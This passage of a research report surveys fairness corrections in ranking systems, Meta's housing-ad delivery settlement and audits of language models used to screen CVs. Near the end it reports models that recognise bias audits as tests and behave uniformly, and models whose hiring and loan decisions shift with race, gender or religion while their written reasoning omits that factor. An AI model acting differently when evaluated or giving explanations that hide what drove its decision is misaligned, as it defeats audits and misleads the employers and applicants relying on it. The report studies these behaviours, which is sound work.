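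Ghosh and colleagues found errors of this kind in real rankings of 3,251 chess players, 3,308 startup founders and 1,115 equestrian athletes. They balanced each list by race and gender together, using another of LinkedIn's algorithms, which can guarantee minimums for any number of groups. They compared the rankings produced using labels treated as accurate with those produced using labels guessed from names or faces. The race labels treated as accurate were the majority view of three crowd workers looking at a photograph.

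Among the chess players, the name-based tools labelled some high-scoring Asian men as white women. These men took places meant for women, who ended up with less attention than in the unadjusted ranking. One tool made the list as a whole less fair than it was without correction. Among the founders, all five people the tools labelled as Hispanic men were white or Asian, so the correction did not help the actual Hispanic men.

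Ghosh and colleagues advise against using guesses about people's groups unless the guesses are extremely accurate. Gender in two categories is easier to guess than race and gender combined. In the LinkedIn audit, gender labels from first names matched manual labels 95% of the time, while automated race labels in four categories matched them only 65.5% of the time. Asking people directly would avoid the guesswork, but only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have reported their race or ethnicity.

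### Pinterest's range of skin tones

*Representation Online Matters* (Silva, Juneja and colleagues, 2023) describes how Pinterest varies the skin tones shown in fashion and beauty results without guessing anything about its users. A computer vision model assigns images to skin tone ranges, and images without visible skin are handled as usual.

Pinterest's first method, *round-robin*, sorts sufficiently relevant images into a separate list for each range and takes the best from each list in turn. This gives variety but ignores how much less relevant the next image may be. The company later moved to a *determinantal point process*, which weighs relevance against similarity. It looks for the set of images Y with the highest value of

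2θ × Σu + log det(S)

where u is each image's relevance score, S is a table of how similar the images are to one another, and θ sets the weight on relevance. For two images with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². Suppose the first image is already in place, and the next could be one with a similarity of 0.9 or one with a similarity of 0.2. The second term is −1.66 for the similar image and −0.04 for the different one. If θ is 5, the different image wins unless its relevance score is more than 0.16 lower.

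A re-ranker can't show images that the search never retrieved. Pinterest therefore also changed the retrieval stage, for example by setting aside the closest matches in each skin tone range so that later steps could not discard them all.

Pinterest measured diversity as the share of searches whose top results included every skin tone range. In live tests lasting several weeks, round-robin raised this share by 250% in search, 270% in related products and 650% in the first feed that new users see. Engagement rose in search and did not change in the other two. In related products, replacing round-robin with the newer method slightly reduced diversity but raised the proportion of users who bought something by 1.3% and increased clicks and saves by more than 5%.

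Silva and colleagues give only relative changes, which may make the gains look larger than they were. The share of new users' feeds that included every range rose by 650%, and since it cannot exceed 100%, it was at most 13% before. A feed needs only one image from each range to count. Still, in related products, the new order also made the images that users clicked or saved more varied. But an employer choosing one person for a job has much more at stake and may be harder to influence.

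### Whether fairer lists change who gets picked

Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, tested this with 1,079 crowd workers acting as employers. They took three sets of ten real profiles from TaskRabbit, a website for hiring help with odd jobs. Each set had seven men and three women, with the women mostly in the lower half. Each participant saw all three sets, each for a different job, and ranked their top four choices from each. The lists followed TaskRabbit's order, a random order or LinkedIn's method, which moved the women to second, fourth and sixth place.

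The table shows the percentage of women among participants' first choices and among all four choices.

| Job | TaskRabbit's order | Random order | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | 10.3 / 23.3 | 22.0 / 27.3 | 27.7 / 28.5 |
| Event staffing | 15.6 / 29.9 | 22.3 / 30.5 | 28.7 / 32.4 |
| Shopping | 20.7 / 28.5 | 24.5 / 31.3 | 27.8 / 32.9 |

In all three jobs, re-ranking raised women's share of first choices to nearly 30%, their share of the list. It had much less effect on their share of all four choices. A regression that controls for each candidate's record implies that each place further down the list cut the odds of being the first choice by about 22%, but cut the odds of being among the four by only about 8%. The order is therefore more likely to sway an employer who hires one person than one who interviews several.

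Random order produced between half and two thirds of the gain in first choices. Much of the benefit therefore came from breaking up TaskRabbit's order, which an employer could do without knowing anyone's gender. But shuffling is practical only for a short list of acceptable candidates, because in a search with thousands of matches it would push the best ones far down the list.

The effect of re-ranking also depended on the candidates' records. It helped most where the women's records resembled the men's but TaskRabbit had placed the women last, raising women's share of all four choices by 5 to 10 percentage points. Where the women had stronger records, participants already chose them often, and re-ranking changed their share by between −2 and +4 points.

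Employers' preferences also limited the effect. Even after accounting for records and rank, participants were less likely to choose women for moving jobs than for event staffing. The researchers then swapped the genders on every profile, so that men were the minority. With re-ranking, men received 30.9% of the choices for moving jobs, compared with 28.5% for women when women were the minority. For shopping, the figures were 28.7% for men and 32.9% for women.

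Some participants adjusted for gender themselves. In a sample of 100 longer written answers, about 12% of respondents said they had deliberately balanced men and women, while 35% preferred to treat similar people alike regardless of gender. A few said they had favoured one gender for one job and made up for it in another. Employers who make such adjustments could cancel or duplicate a platform's own.

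The participants were crowd workers earning a 15-cent bonus, and they had a reason to trust the ranking because the researchers had told them it used information they could not see. The researchers also picked lists in which re-ranking could help. However, all ten candidates fitted on one page, so the experiment could not measure the benefit of moving someone up from a page that recruiters never open.

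Recent work has not settled the question. The 2025 LinkedIn audit had no data on whom recruiters contacted or hired. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), which compares how people, AI and the two together match CVs to jobs, notes that few studies compare the fairness of these approaches. A platform could run the missing test by repeating LinkedIn's 2018 experiment and counting messages, interviews and job offers separately for men and women.

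## Meta's adjustment of housing advertisements

An auction determines which advertisement each person sees on Facebook and Instagram, so Meta has to influence the outcome by changing bids rather than reordering a list directly. It began doing this for US housing advertisements in January 2023, under a court-approved settlement with published targets. The adjustment brought the mix of people who saw an advertisement closer to that of the advertiser's chosen audience, but in an outside test it also reduced the number of people an advertiser reached for the same money.

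### Skewed delivery from neutral targeting

An advertiser chooses an audience, such as adults living near an apartment building, and sets a budget. Whenever someone in that audience reaches a spot where an advertisement can appear, Meta holds an auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that determines the winner:

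total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a particular person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Meta also usually sets the bid on the advertiser's behalf.

Suppose an apartment advertisement bids $1 for a click and has a quality score of 0.005, and its strongest rival has a total value of 0.03. If Meta predicts a 3% chance of a click from one man and a 2% chance from one woman, the advertisement's total value is 0.035 in his auction and 0.025 in hers, so he sees it and she doesn't. A difference of one percentage point in the predicted chance of a click can therefore exclude someone the advertiser wanted to reach.

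Imana and colleagues credit Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues with the first method for isolating the platform's effect on who sees an advertisement. In 2019, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues ran pairs of advertisements with the same neutral targeting, so that the advertiser's choices could not explain a difference in who saw them. Delivery was still skewed by gender and race. Later audits used similar pairs and found skewed delivery of job and education advertisements. Meta (2023) acknowledged that people's interests and activity could affect how advertisements reach different groups even when advertisers can't target by gender, age or postcode.

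### The 2022 settlement

The Justice Department sued Meta on 21 June 2022 and announced a settlement the same day. The department described the case as its first challenging algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* summarises three practices alleged in the case. Meta allegedly encouraged advertisers to include or exclude people by protected characteristics. Its tool for finding people who resembled an advertiser's chosen audience allegedly relied partly on those characteristics, as did the algorithms that chose who in the audience would see an advertisement.

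Meta denied wrongdoing (Reuters, 2022) but agreed to pay $115,054, the maximum civil penalty. It also agreed to stop using the lookalike tool for housing advertisements and to offer housing advertisers no targeting options that directly describe or relate to protected characteristics. These changes dealt with the first two practices. For the third, Meta agreed to build the *Variance Reduction System*, which adjusts delivery while an advertisement is running.

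### The gap that Meta agreed to limit

The system compares two figures for each group. The *delivery ratio* is the group's share of an advertisement's impressions, where an impression is one showing of an advertisement to one person. The *eligible ratio* is the group's share of all impressions, from any advertiser, that the target audience received on Meta in the previous 30 days.

The eligible ratio therefore gives more weight to people who see more advertisements. If an audience contains 500 men who each saw 20 advertisements and 500 women who each saw 30, the eligible ratio is 40% for men and 60% for women, although the audience is evenly split.

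The gap between the two sets of ratios is

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

where the sum runs over the groups. (This is not the variance of ordinary statistics.) Suppose the eligible ratio is 50% for each sex, but men receive 40% of the impressions and women 60%. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 0.1, because a tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men to close the gap. The system calculates variance separately for sex and for four estimated racial categories: Black, Hispanic, white and other.

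This is a form of demographic parity within the audience the advertiser chose. In the example, men receive 0.8 times their eligible share and women 1.2 times theirs, which gives an impact ratio of 0.67. The settlement sets targets for variances of 10% and 5%. With two equal groups, a variance of 5% corresponds to an impact ratio of 0.82, just above the four-fifths guideline.

A small group gets much less protection. If Black users account for 10% of eligible impressions, an advertisement that no Black user sees can have a variance of only 10%, which meets the looser limit.

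### How the controller changes bids

Meta's engineers describe the mechanism in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). While an advertisement is running, the system counts its impressions by group in batches, estimating race from surname and postcode. It then adds random noise to each batch's counts to make it harder to work out any individual's group.

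The noise matters most for small campaigns. After 100 batches, the total count is 100 times as large as after one, but the typical error from the noise is only ten times as large, so the relative error falls by 90%. Imana and colleagues complain that Meta's documentation omits the batch size and the strength of the privacy protection.

Each time someone in the audience could be shown the ad, a controller receives the direction of the current gap, such as "women have had too few impressions", and a numerical summary of the person's activity, produced by a model trained to predict clicks. The controller doesn't receive the person's sex or race, so it can favour women only by recognising activity more common among them. The same kind of proxy makes deleting a group column ineffective, but here the controller uses it to narrow a gap.

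The controller learns from simulated auctions in which the system has raised bids. Each batch's score is the number of impressions that went to underserved groups minus the number that went to overserved groups. If women are underserved and a batch of ten impressions goes to seven women and three men, the score is four, plus or minus noise. The controller receives only this score. By fitting the scores of many batches, it learns which activity summaries tend to raise the score and which tend to lower it.

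Meta trained one controller for gender and another for race. In the design the engineers found most effective, the two have equal weight, and the system raises an advertiser's bid only if both controllers' outputs favor an increase. It then multiplies the bid by a fixed number. In the apartment example, a multiplier of 1.5 would raise the advertisement's total value for the woman from 0.025 to 0.035, and she would see it.

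The engineers tested one version that only raises bids and another that either raises or lowers every bid. They chose an increase large enough to put a housing advertisement at the top of the auction in about 40% of past cases, and a reduction large enough to put it at the bottom in about 85%. The second version is therefore better at keeping an advertisement from an overserved group than at getting it to an underserved one.

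### Meta's two-week live test

Timmaraju and colleagues compared both versions with uncorrected delivery, first in simulation and then in a two-week test on Meta's real advertising system. The table shows how much each version reduced the share of housing advertisements with a variance above 10%.

| Version | Gender, simulation | Gender, live | Race, simulation | Race, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
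| Raises bids only | 84% | 54% | 51% | 30% |
| Raises and lowers bids | 92% | 76% | 68% | 54% |

These reductions are relative, so if 30 in every 100 advertisements had been over the limit for race, the better version would have left about 14 over it. The engineers attribute the weaker live results to the overhead of running the system in production and to a simulator that does not perfectly imitate real auctions. The improvement was fast in the first few days and leveled off after about two weeks.

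Lowering bids helped advertisements meet the limit. But an advertisement can meet it by reaching more people in one group or fewer in the other, and this measure does not show which happened.

### Targets and compliance reports

In January 2023, the parties agreed on targets for the share of housing advertisements that must stay within each limit. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out the targets in a letter to the court, in three stages, with the final targets due by the end of that year. The consulting firm Guidehouse reviewed the results every four months. The table covers advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions, which the Department described as the vast majority. The results come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and its two later reports of the same title, from March and October 2024.

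| Limit on variance | First target | Jan–Apr 2023 | Final target | Sep–Dec 2023 | May–Aug 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

Meta met all of these targets, as well as slightly lower targets that also covered advertisements with as few as 300 impressions. The results for race were weaker throughout, and even in the last period about one in seven of the larger advertisements exceeded the 10% limit.

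The reports are not fully independent of Meta, which proposed Guidehouse and pays it, although the Justice Department had to consent. For each advertisement, Meta supplies the eligible and actual impressions by group, and Guidehouse recalculates the variance. Its results matched Meta's exactly in all three reports, which confirms the arithmetic but not the impression counts Meta supplied. Guidehouse also tested Meta's calculations on invented users and advertisements. According to Imana and colleagues, Guidehouse receives no information on costs and runs no test advertisements.

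According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, Meta must provide any information needed to verify compliance, and the court can settle disputes over what Meta must disclose. But the targets concern only variance, so a reviewer could verify all of them without learning what advertisers paid or how many different people their ads reached.

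In Guidehouse's tests on invented data, the privacy noise raised the average variance from 5.0% to 6.7% and cut the share of advertisements within the 5% limit from 54% to 33%. For one advertisement, 30 calculations from the same impressions gave variances between 2.9% and 26.3%. On average the noise makes Meta's record look worse, so it is not a reason to doubt that Meta met the targets. However, Meta's controller also relies on noisy counts, so it may sometimes adjust an advertisement's delivery in the wrong direction.

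In late 2023, Guidehouse's work also led Meta to discover a fault in the software that samples each eligible audience. About one sample in ten contained fewer than three quarters of the users requested. Meta's result for race at the 10% limit was only 1.3 points above the target, but Guidehouse calculated that the fault could not have inflated the results enough to change whether Meta met its targets.

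### An outside test with 36 pairs

The Justice Department predicted in January 2023 that the system would substantially reduce variances. *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023), by a Meta vice president, says the first two compliance reports confirm that Meta met the agreed standards. Neither account mentions the cost to advertisers or the number of people reached. Imana and colleagues measured both, using only the tools available to ordinary advertisers.

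The researchers wanted to run the same advertisement with and without the correction. They couldn't do this with housing advertisements, because Meta requires advertisers to declare them, which turns the correction on. Instead, they used six advertisements for other things and declared one copy of each as housing. They expected Meta to show one, for a hair product, disproportionately to Black women and another, for golf, disproportionately to white men. Of the other four, two were for education, one was for insurance and one was for a financial product.

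The researchers built their audiences from public voter records in North Carolina. Each list contained 30,000 people, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Meta does not report viewers' race, so for the tests on race the researchers took Black voters from some media markets and white voters from others, then inferred race from each impression's location. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and averaged about 1,500 impressions. The two copies went to different random audiences so that they would not compete with each other. Six advertisements, two characteristics and three repetitions made 36 pairs.

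The system did what the settlement required. In all 18 pairs, the variance for race was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, and in 15 pairs the system brought it below 5%. The variance for gender needed less correction, since it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 uncorrected copies.

This test is weakened by the fact that outsiders can't see the eligible ratio. The researchers estimated it by averaging the delivery ratios of the corrected advertisements, which gave 42% Black and 58% white. This is partly circular, because a system that steered every advertisement towards the same wrong mix would appear to succeed. A separate check makes that possibility less likely. Meta could match only some of the listed voters to accounts, and its audience-size tool estimated that the matched accounts were 43% Black and 57% white. The tool counts people instead of impressions, but the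 two estimates are close.

### Fewer people reached for the same money

Across the 36 pairs, the corrected copies reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.0%. With a fixed budget, these two figures largely measure the same effect. Imana and colleagues conclude that the system makes impressions scarcer and passes the cost to advertisers, who see neither the changes to their bids nor the effect on their prices. The strong reductions in Meta's design are a plausible cause, although the test could not isolate their effect.

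The researchers looked at the hair-product advertisement more closely, using three pairs that measured race and three that measured gender. In four of the six, the corrected copy reached fewer people in both groups. In a fifth pair, one group lost a substantial part of its exposure and the other did not gain correspondingly. These are real cases of levelling down, which earlier research on advertising had found mainly in simulations. Black people and women had been seeing more of this advertisement, and both groups lost exposure.

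Six pairs from one advertisement are too few to show how often levelling down occurs. The average fall in reach is better evidence, but it comes from one-day campaigns with small budgets. The system took a few hours to start working, so it had less time to act than it would in a campaign lasting weeks. The hair and golf advertisements were chosen because their delivery was likely to be very uneven. If ordinary apartment advertisements need less correction, they may lose less reach.

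### Weaker correction for jobs and credit

In October 2023, Meta voluntarily extended the system to US employment and credit advertisements, which the settlement's targets do not cover. To test whether the correction was as strong as it was for housing, Imana and colleagues declared copies of the hair-product advertisement as employment or credit and ran each on three audiences.

| How the researchers declared the advertisement | Share of impressions that went to Black users |
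|---|---|
| Not declared | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The employment and credit versions remained more than ten points away from the estimated eligible share of 42%. Their results were much closer to those with no correction than to those of the housing version.

This test used only one advertisement, which was not for a job or a loan. But the contents, budget and type of audience were the same in each case, so the most likely explanation is that Meta applies a looser limit where no court enforces one. Meta could settle the question by publishing its targets and results for these categories.

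### What the settlement leaves out

The settlement counts impressions instead of people. Imana and colleagues give the example of an advertisement that appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. If the eligible audience is evenly split between men and women, the variance is zero, although 100 times as many men as women have seen the advertisement. They recommend measuring *reach*, the number of different people who see an advertisement.

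Every advertisement above the minimum size also counts equally, whether it had 1,000 impressions or a million. Meta could therefore meet its targets by correcting small campaigns and leaving the largest ones alone. To estimate how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues used nearly 33,000 political advertisements from 2024, with a total of 1.3 billion impressions. The target for race allows 19% of the larger advertisements to exceed the 10% limit. If those were the largest 19%, they would account for 79% of all impressions, compared with about 19% if they were chosen at random.

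The researchers raise this as a possibility but did not observe it. Guidehouse's figures are weak evidence in Meta's favour. In the summer of 2024, 83.8% of advertisements with at least 300 impressions met the 10% limit for race, compared with 85.5% of those with more than 1,000, so those with 300 to 1,000 complied less often. The figures don't show how campaigns with a million impressions performed, but Guidehouse has the impression counts needed to check. Imana and colleagues recommend that check, along with separate targets for small and large campaigns.

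The settlement also doesn't require the total number of impressions to stay the same, so Meta can comply by levelling down. The researchers suggest requiring that a corrected advertisement receive at least as many impressions as it would have without correction. That number would have to be estimated, but Meta already runs comparisons of this kind. The rule should also cover reach, or Meta could satisfy it by showing the advertisement to the same people more often.

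*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) turns these criticisms into minimum standards for regulators. The explainer, written for the advocacy group Upturn, draws its evidence from Imana and colleagues, so it does not independently support their findings. It adds that the system ignores other protected characteristics, such as disability and national origin, as well as combinations of race and gender. It also argues that a fairness goal should not depend on earlier delivery, as the eligible ratio does. If Meta's algorithms showed women fewer advertisements of every kind, women's eligible ratio would fall, and the system's target would fall with it.

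### Splitting the budget by group

Imana and colleagues tested a simpler correction to find out whether the loss of reach was unavoidable. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign under Meta's system. Across 36 comparisons, the split budget reached more Black, white, male and female users in the vast majority of cases, and at a lower cost per person.

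A split budget prevents nearly all of an advertisement's money from going to the group most likely to click. Within each group, Meta can still look for the people most likely to respond. The advertiser also knows how much it spends on each group, whereas the effect of Meta's bid multiplier is hidden.

However, equal spending doesn't guarantee equal exposure. If it costs 2 cents to reach a man and 2.5 cents to reach a woman, $10 for each group reaches 500 men and 400 women. Each additional characteristic also multiplies the number of campaigns and shrinks each one's budget. Combining two sexes with Meta's four racial categories would already require eight campaigns.

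Advertisers usually lack the data to split a budget this way, and Meta bars housing advertisers from targeting by protected characteristics. Meta would have to split the budget itself by assigning each user to a campaign according to sex and estimated race. In the United States, that would carry a greater risk of a disparate treatment claim than using a controller that never receives a person's group. Imana and colleagues don't propose budget splitting as a final solution, but it reached more people than Meta's system on the same budget, which is good evidence that Meta could reduce the cost of its correction.

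### The end of court oversight

The settlement required Meta to meet the targets and report its results until 27 June 2026, unless the parties or the court extended its term.

The public record does not show what happened next. As of November 2025, the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse had no entries after January 2023. The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case lists five Guidehouse reports, the last covering the period to August 2024. That page and the department's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination* (2025) both date from January 2025.

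An extension seems unlikely, since the department had by then turned against disparate-impact liability. Meta could have kept the correction running voluntarily, just as it chose to introduce it for job and credit advertisements. But those two categories are the best available evidence of how strongly Meta corrects delivery without a court-enforced target, and their correction was slight in the outside test.

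## Correcting language and image models at the point of use

Meta can steer its housing advertisements because it runs the auctions and counts impressions by group. An employer that rents a language model to screen CVs has much less control, because it can't retrain the model and rarely knows what data the developer used. The developer can't settle on one fairness target because other customers use the same model to draft contracts and answer medical questions. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) therefore recommends that developers disclose how they built a system and evaluate it under different designs and inputs, rather than prescribing outcomes such as selection rates within 80% of each other.

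Often nobody tallies the decisions made with a language or image model, so there are no overall results to correct. For example, a manager who pastes three CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best one leaves no record for calculating an impact ratio. Most remedies therefore act on one request at a time, by changing the model's input text or its internal calculations.

### Measuring bias by changing a name

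Without a record of real decisions, auditors create their own record by giving the model paired profiles like those described earlier for testing loan officers. Economists developed this method to test human employers. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with more than 83,000 applications in which distinctively Black names lowered employers' contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

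Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied the method to 14 language models, giving each one 24,024 pairs of candidates for real US entry-level jobs. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. If b is the number of pairs in which it accepted only the candidate with a white-associated name, c the number in which it accepted only the one with a Black-associated name, and n the number of pairs, then

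gap = (b − c) / n

For OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, b was 953 and c was 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. The name made no difference in the other 94% of pairs. If names had no effect, each of the 1,396 split decisions would be equally likely to go either way, and a division this uneven would almost never occur.

The method detects unequal treatment of identical applications, but not gaps that arise because real applicants' CVs differ. For example, a model that ignored names could still reject more women if it penalised career breaks.

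### Screening audits that point in opposite directions

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the oldest model that Gao and colleagues tested, and the only one that significantly favoured white-associated or male names. The table shows results for five of the models in percentage points, where a positive figure means the model favoured white or male candidates.

| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
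|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Neither of GPT-5.4-mini's gaps is distinguishable from zero. The largest gaps in the audit were 3.01 points in favour of Black-associated names, for a small Llama model, and 5.80 points in favour of women, for Claude 3 Haiku. Seven of the 13 newer models still significantly favoured Black-associated names after a correction for testing many models.

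Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training overcorrected an earlier bias and has since moved towards neutrality. The overcorrection is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak because the trend starts from a single 2023 model.

An earlier audit found the reverse. According to the University of Washington, three models that ranked CVs favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names only 11% of the time. They never favoured Black male names over white male ones. These were embedding models, which turn each CV and job description into a list of numbers and rank CVs by how similar their lists are to the job description's. They don't write answers, so developers' efforts to make chatbots' answers fair may not have affected them.

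The question an auditor asks can also affect the result. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five older models to act as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert and estimate a salary. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a recruiter, estimated $899 more for them.

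Part of that gap came from wording. The male versions used adjectives such as "decisive" and the female versions used ones such as "empathetic", to imitate how people often describe men and women. When the researchers gave both versions of 300 CVs the same adjectives, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as a recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

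DeepSeek models appear in both audits, favouring women for interviews in one and men for pay in the other. The versions and the CVs may have differed, but the two findings are compatible. An employer that used a model for both tasks could interview more women but offer them lower pay than men.

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment on six models that anyone can download. Job advertisements written in assertive, stereotypically masculine language lowered the models' scores for women, and more communal language partly reversed the effect.

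*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) reports better results for the most recent models. The audit sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of its 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant gap after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the models shortlisted Black candidates 0.2 percentage points less often than white ones, a difference within the margin of error. They also rated Black candidates 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, which was not significant after the correction.

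When the models ranked four candidates, the one listed first gained 0.11 places on average, an effect about as large as any demographic effect, or larger. An employer can remove that advantage by shuffling the list.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models can usually identify the standard audit as a test. When the same application appeared under four names, the models ranked all four equal every time. When asked the purpose of the request, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They behaved the same way when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't prove that the models were suppressing a racial preference, but a test that always ends in a tie can't reveal one either. The researchers therefore drew their conclusions about rankings from sets of candidates with different qualifications, where the comparison between groups was less obvious.

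### What system cards report

Developers publish the results of their own safety tests in *system cards*, which accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model performs similarly to earlier ones on prompts about bias and integrity, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* reports the same for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. These results should reassure a customer only if the earlier models did well at the customer's own task.

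Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5 for political bias on 500 prompts. Political bias is separate from gender bias, since a chatbot could discuss immigration even-handedly and still suggest a lower salary for a woman than for a man with the same CV.

An employer needs to know how often a model's answer changes when only the applicant's name changes, given the employer's own instructions and job descriptions. A developer's general test can't supply that figure, because small changes to the set-up can make the answers differ by name.

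### How realistic details defeated anti-bias prompts

The simplest correction is to tell the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions, ranging from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. They used about 110 real IT CVs and changed the names to signal race and gender. When the prompt contained little else, the instructions kept the racial gap in interview rates below two percentage points in all four open models in the main comparison.

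The researchers then added realistic details to the prompt, such as a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates, although the prompt still contained the anti-bias instructions. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction.

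Asking those three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For this test, the researchers replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected almost everyone, with an older version. Some combinations of model, context and instruction produced gaps of up to 15 points, so an employer can't assume that a prompt that passed a fairness test will still work after someone edits another part of it.

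Wherever these details created a gap, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page caused the gap, but the gap remained about as large after they deleted that language, and they did not establish the cause.

These results limit the conclusions that can be drawn from Vohra and Ravikiran's more reassuring audit. The audit tested newer models, but its prompts were minimal, much like those in the simple condition where the older models also looked fair. Karvonen and Marks's set-up was not fully realistic either, since it typically left out detailed job descriptions.

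### Explanations that leave out the reason

An employer may not be able to detect this bias by reading the model's reasoning. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and none of its explanations mentioned either.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) presents an automated search for such hidden influences. One language model proposes features that might affect a decision and rewrites applications to strengthen or remove each feature. The system then tests whether the target model's decisions change and whether its reasoning cites the feature. It reports a feature only if the reasoning cites it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

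The search covered hiring, loan and university admission decisions by seven models. In 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when a sentence linked the applicant to a minority religion. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed.

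The search also found influences that an audit of names would miss, including Spanish fluency and the formality of the writing. Some of these may be relevant to a job. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect and let the user judge whether an effect is unfair.

### Removing names or averaging over them

Removing the name, title and pronouns from a CV prevents them from directly affecting a model's output, but the descriptive words remain. In Keita and colleagues' salary test, the name, title and pronouns accounted for only about a third to three fifths of the gap between men and women in the cases where they had a measurable effect. The descriptive words accounted for the rest.

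Other details can reveal race. Karvonen and Marks added a college affiliation to anonymised CVs, either a historically Black college or a mostly white one of similar standing in the same city. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) also examines bias from subtle social and cultural markers in anonymised CVs.

Hiding names from people also doesn't correct a model that learned from their earlier choices. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, removed names and photographs from recruiters' search results in 2021. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* reports that the recommendation model Jobindex introduced in 2023 still suggested women at 0.64 times the rate of men. The model may have learned this pattern from choices recruiters made when they could see names and photographs.

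Alternatively, an employer can score every CV under several names and average the results. If a model gives a CV 70 points with a white-associated name and 76 with a Black-associated one, the CV gets 73 whichever of the two names the applicant has. The employer doesn't need to know the applicant's race.

With yes-or-no answers, the employer also needs a rule for split decisions, which made up about 6% of GPT-3.5-turbo's pairs. Interviewing everyone who gets at least one "yes" levels up by giving split cases the better result, whereas requiring two "yes" answers levels down. Each added identity requires another run of the model, so covering all of Keita and colleagues' combinations would take twelve runs. Averaging neutralises only the details that the employer swaps, so a college or club can still affect the score.

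### Editing the model's activations

Karvonen and Marks instead intervene inside the model. Each layer of a language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. Any average difference between the activations for otherwise similar applications from Black and white candidates defines a direction, which the researchers treat as the model's internal signal of race.

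They found such directions for race and for gender using a separate set of artificial decision scenarios. They then adjusted the activations while the model read each CV. For a single direction, the new activation is

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

where v is the original activation, u is the direction with its length set to 1, ⟨v, u⟩ is v's position along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the averages are 2 and 6, the midpoint is 4. A CV at 5.5 and another at 2.5 both move to 4, and nothing changes at right angles to the direction. The researchers made this adjustment in every layer and for every piece of text.

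A simpler edit sets every activation's component along the direction to zero. This worked on two of the models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, perhaps because zero was too far from the values they normally produce.

With the midpoint edit, the gaps in the realistic tests usually fell below one percentage point and always stayed below 2.5. The edit also reduced the gap caused by college affiliations, although the researchers had found the directions without using any college names. In tests where the models had shown no bias, overall acceptance rates changed by no more than 1.8 points.

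To check for damage to other abilities, Karvonen and Marks gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

| Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
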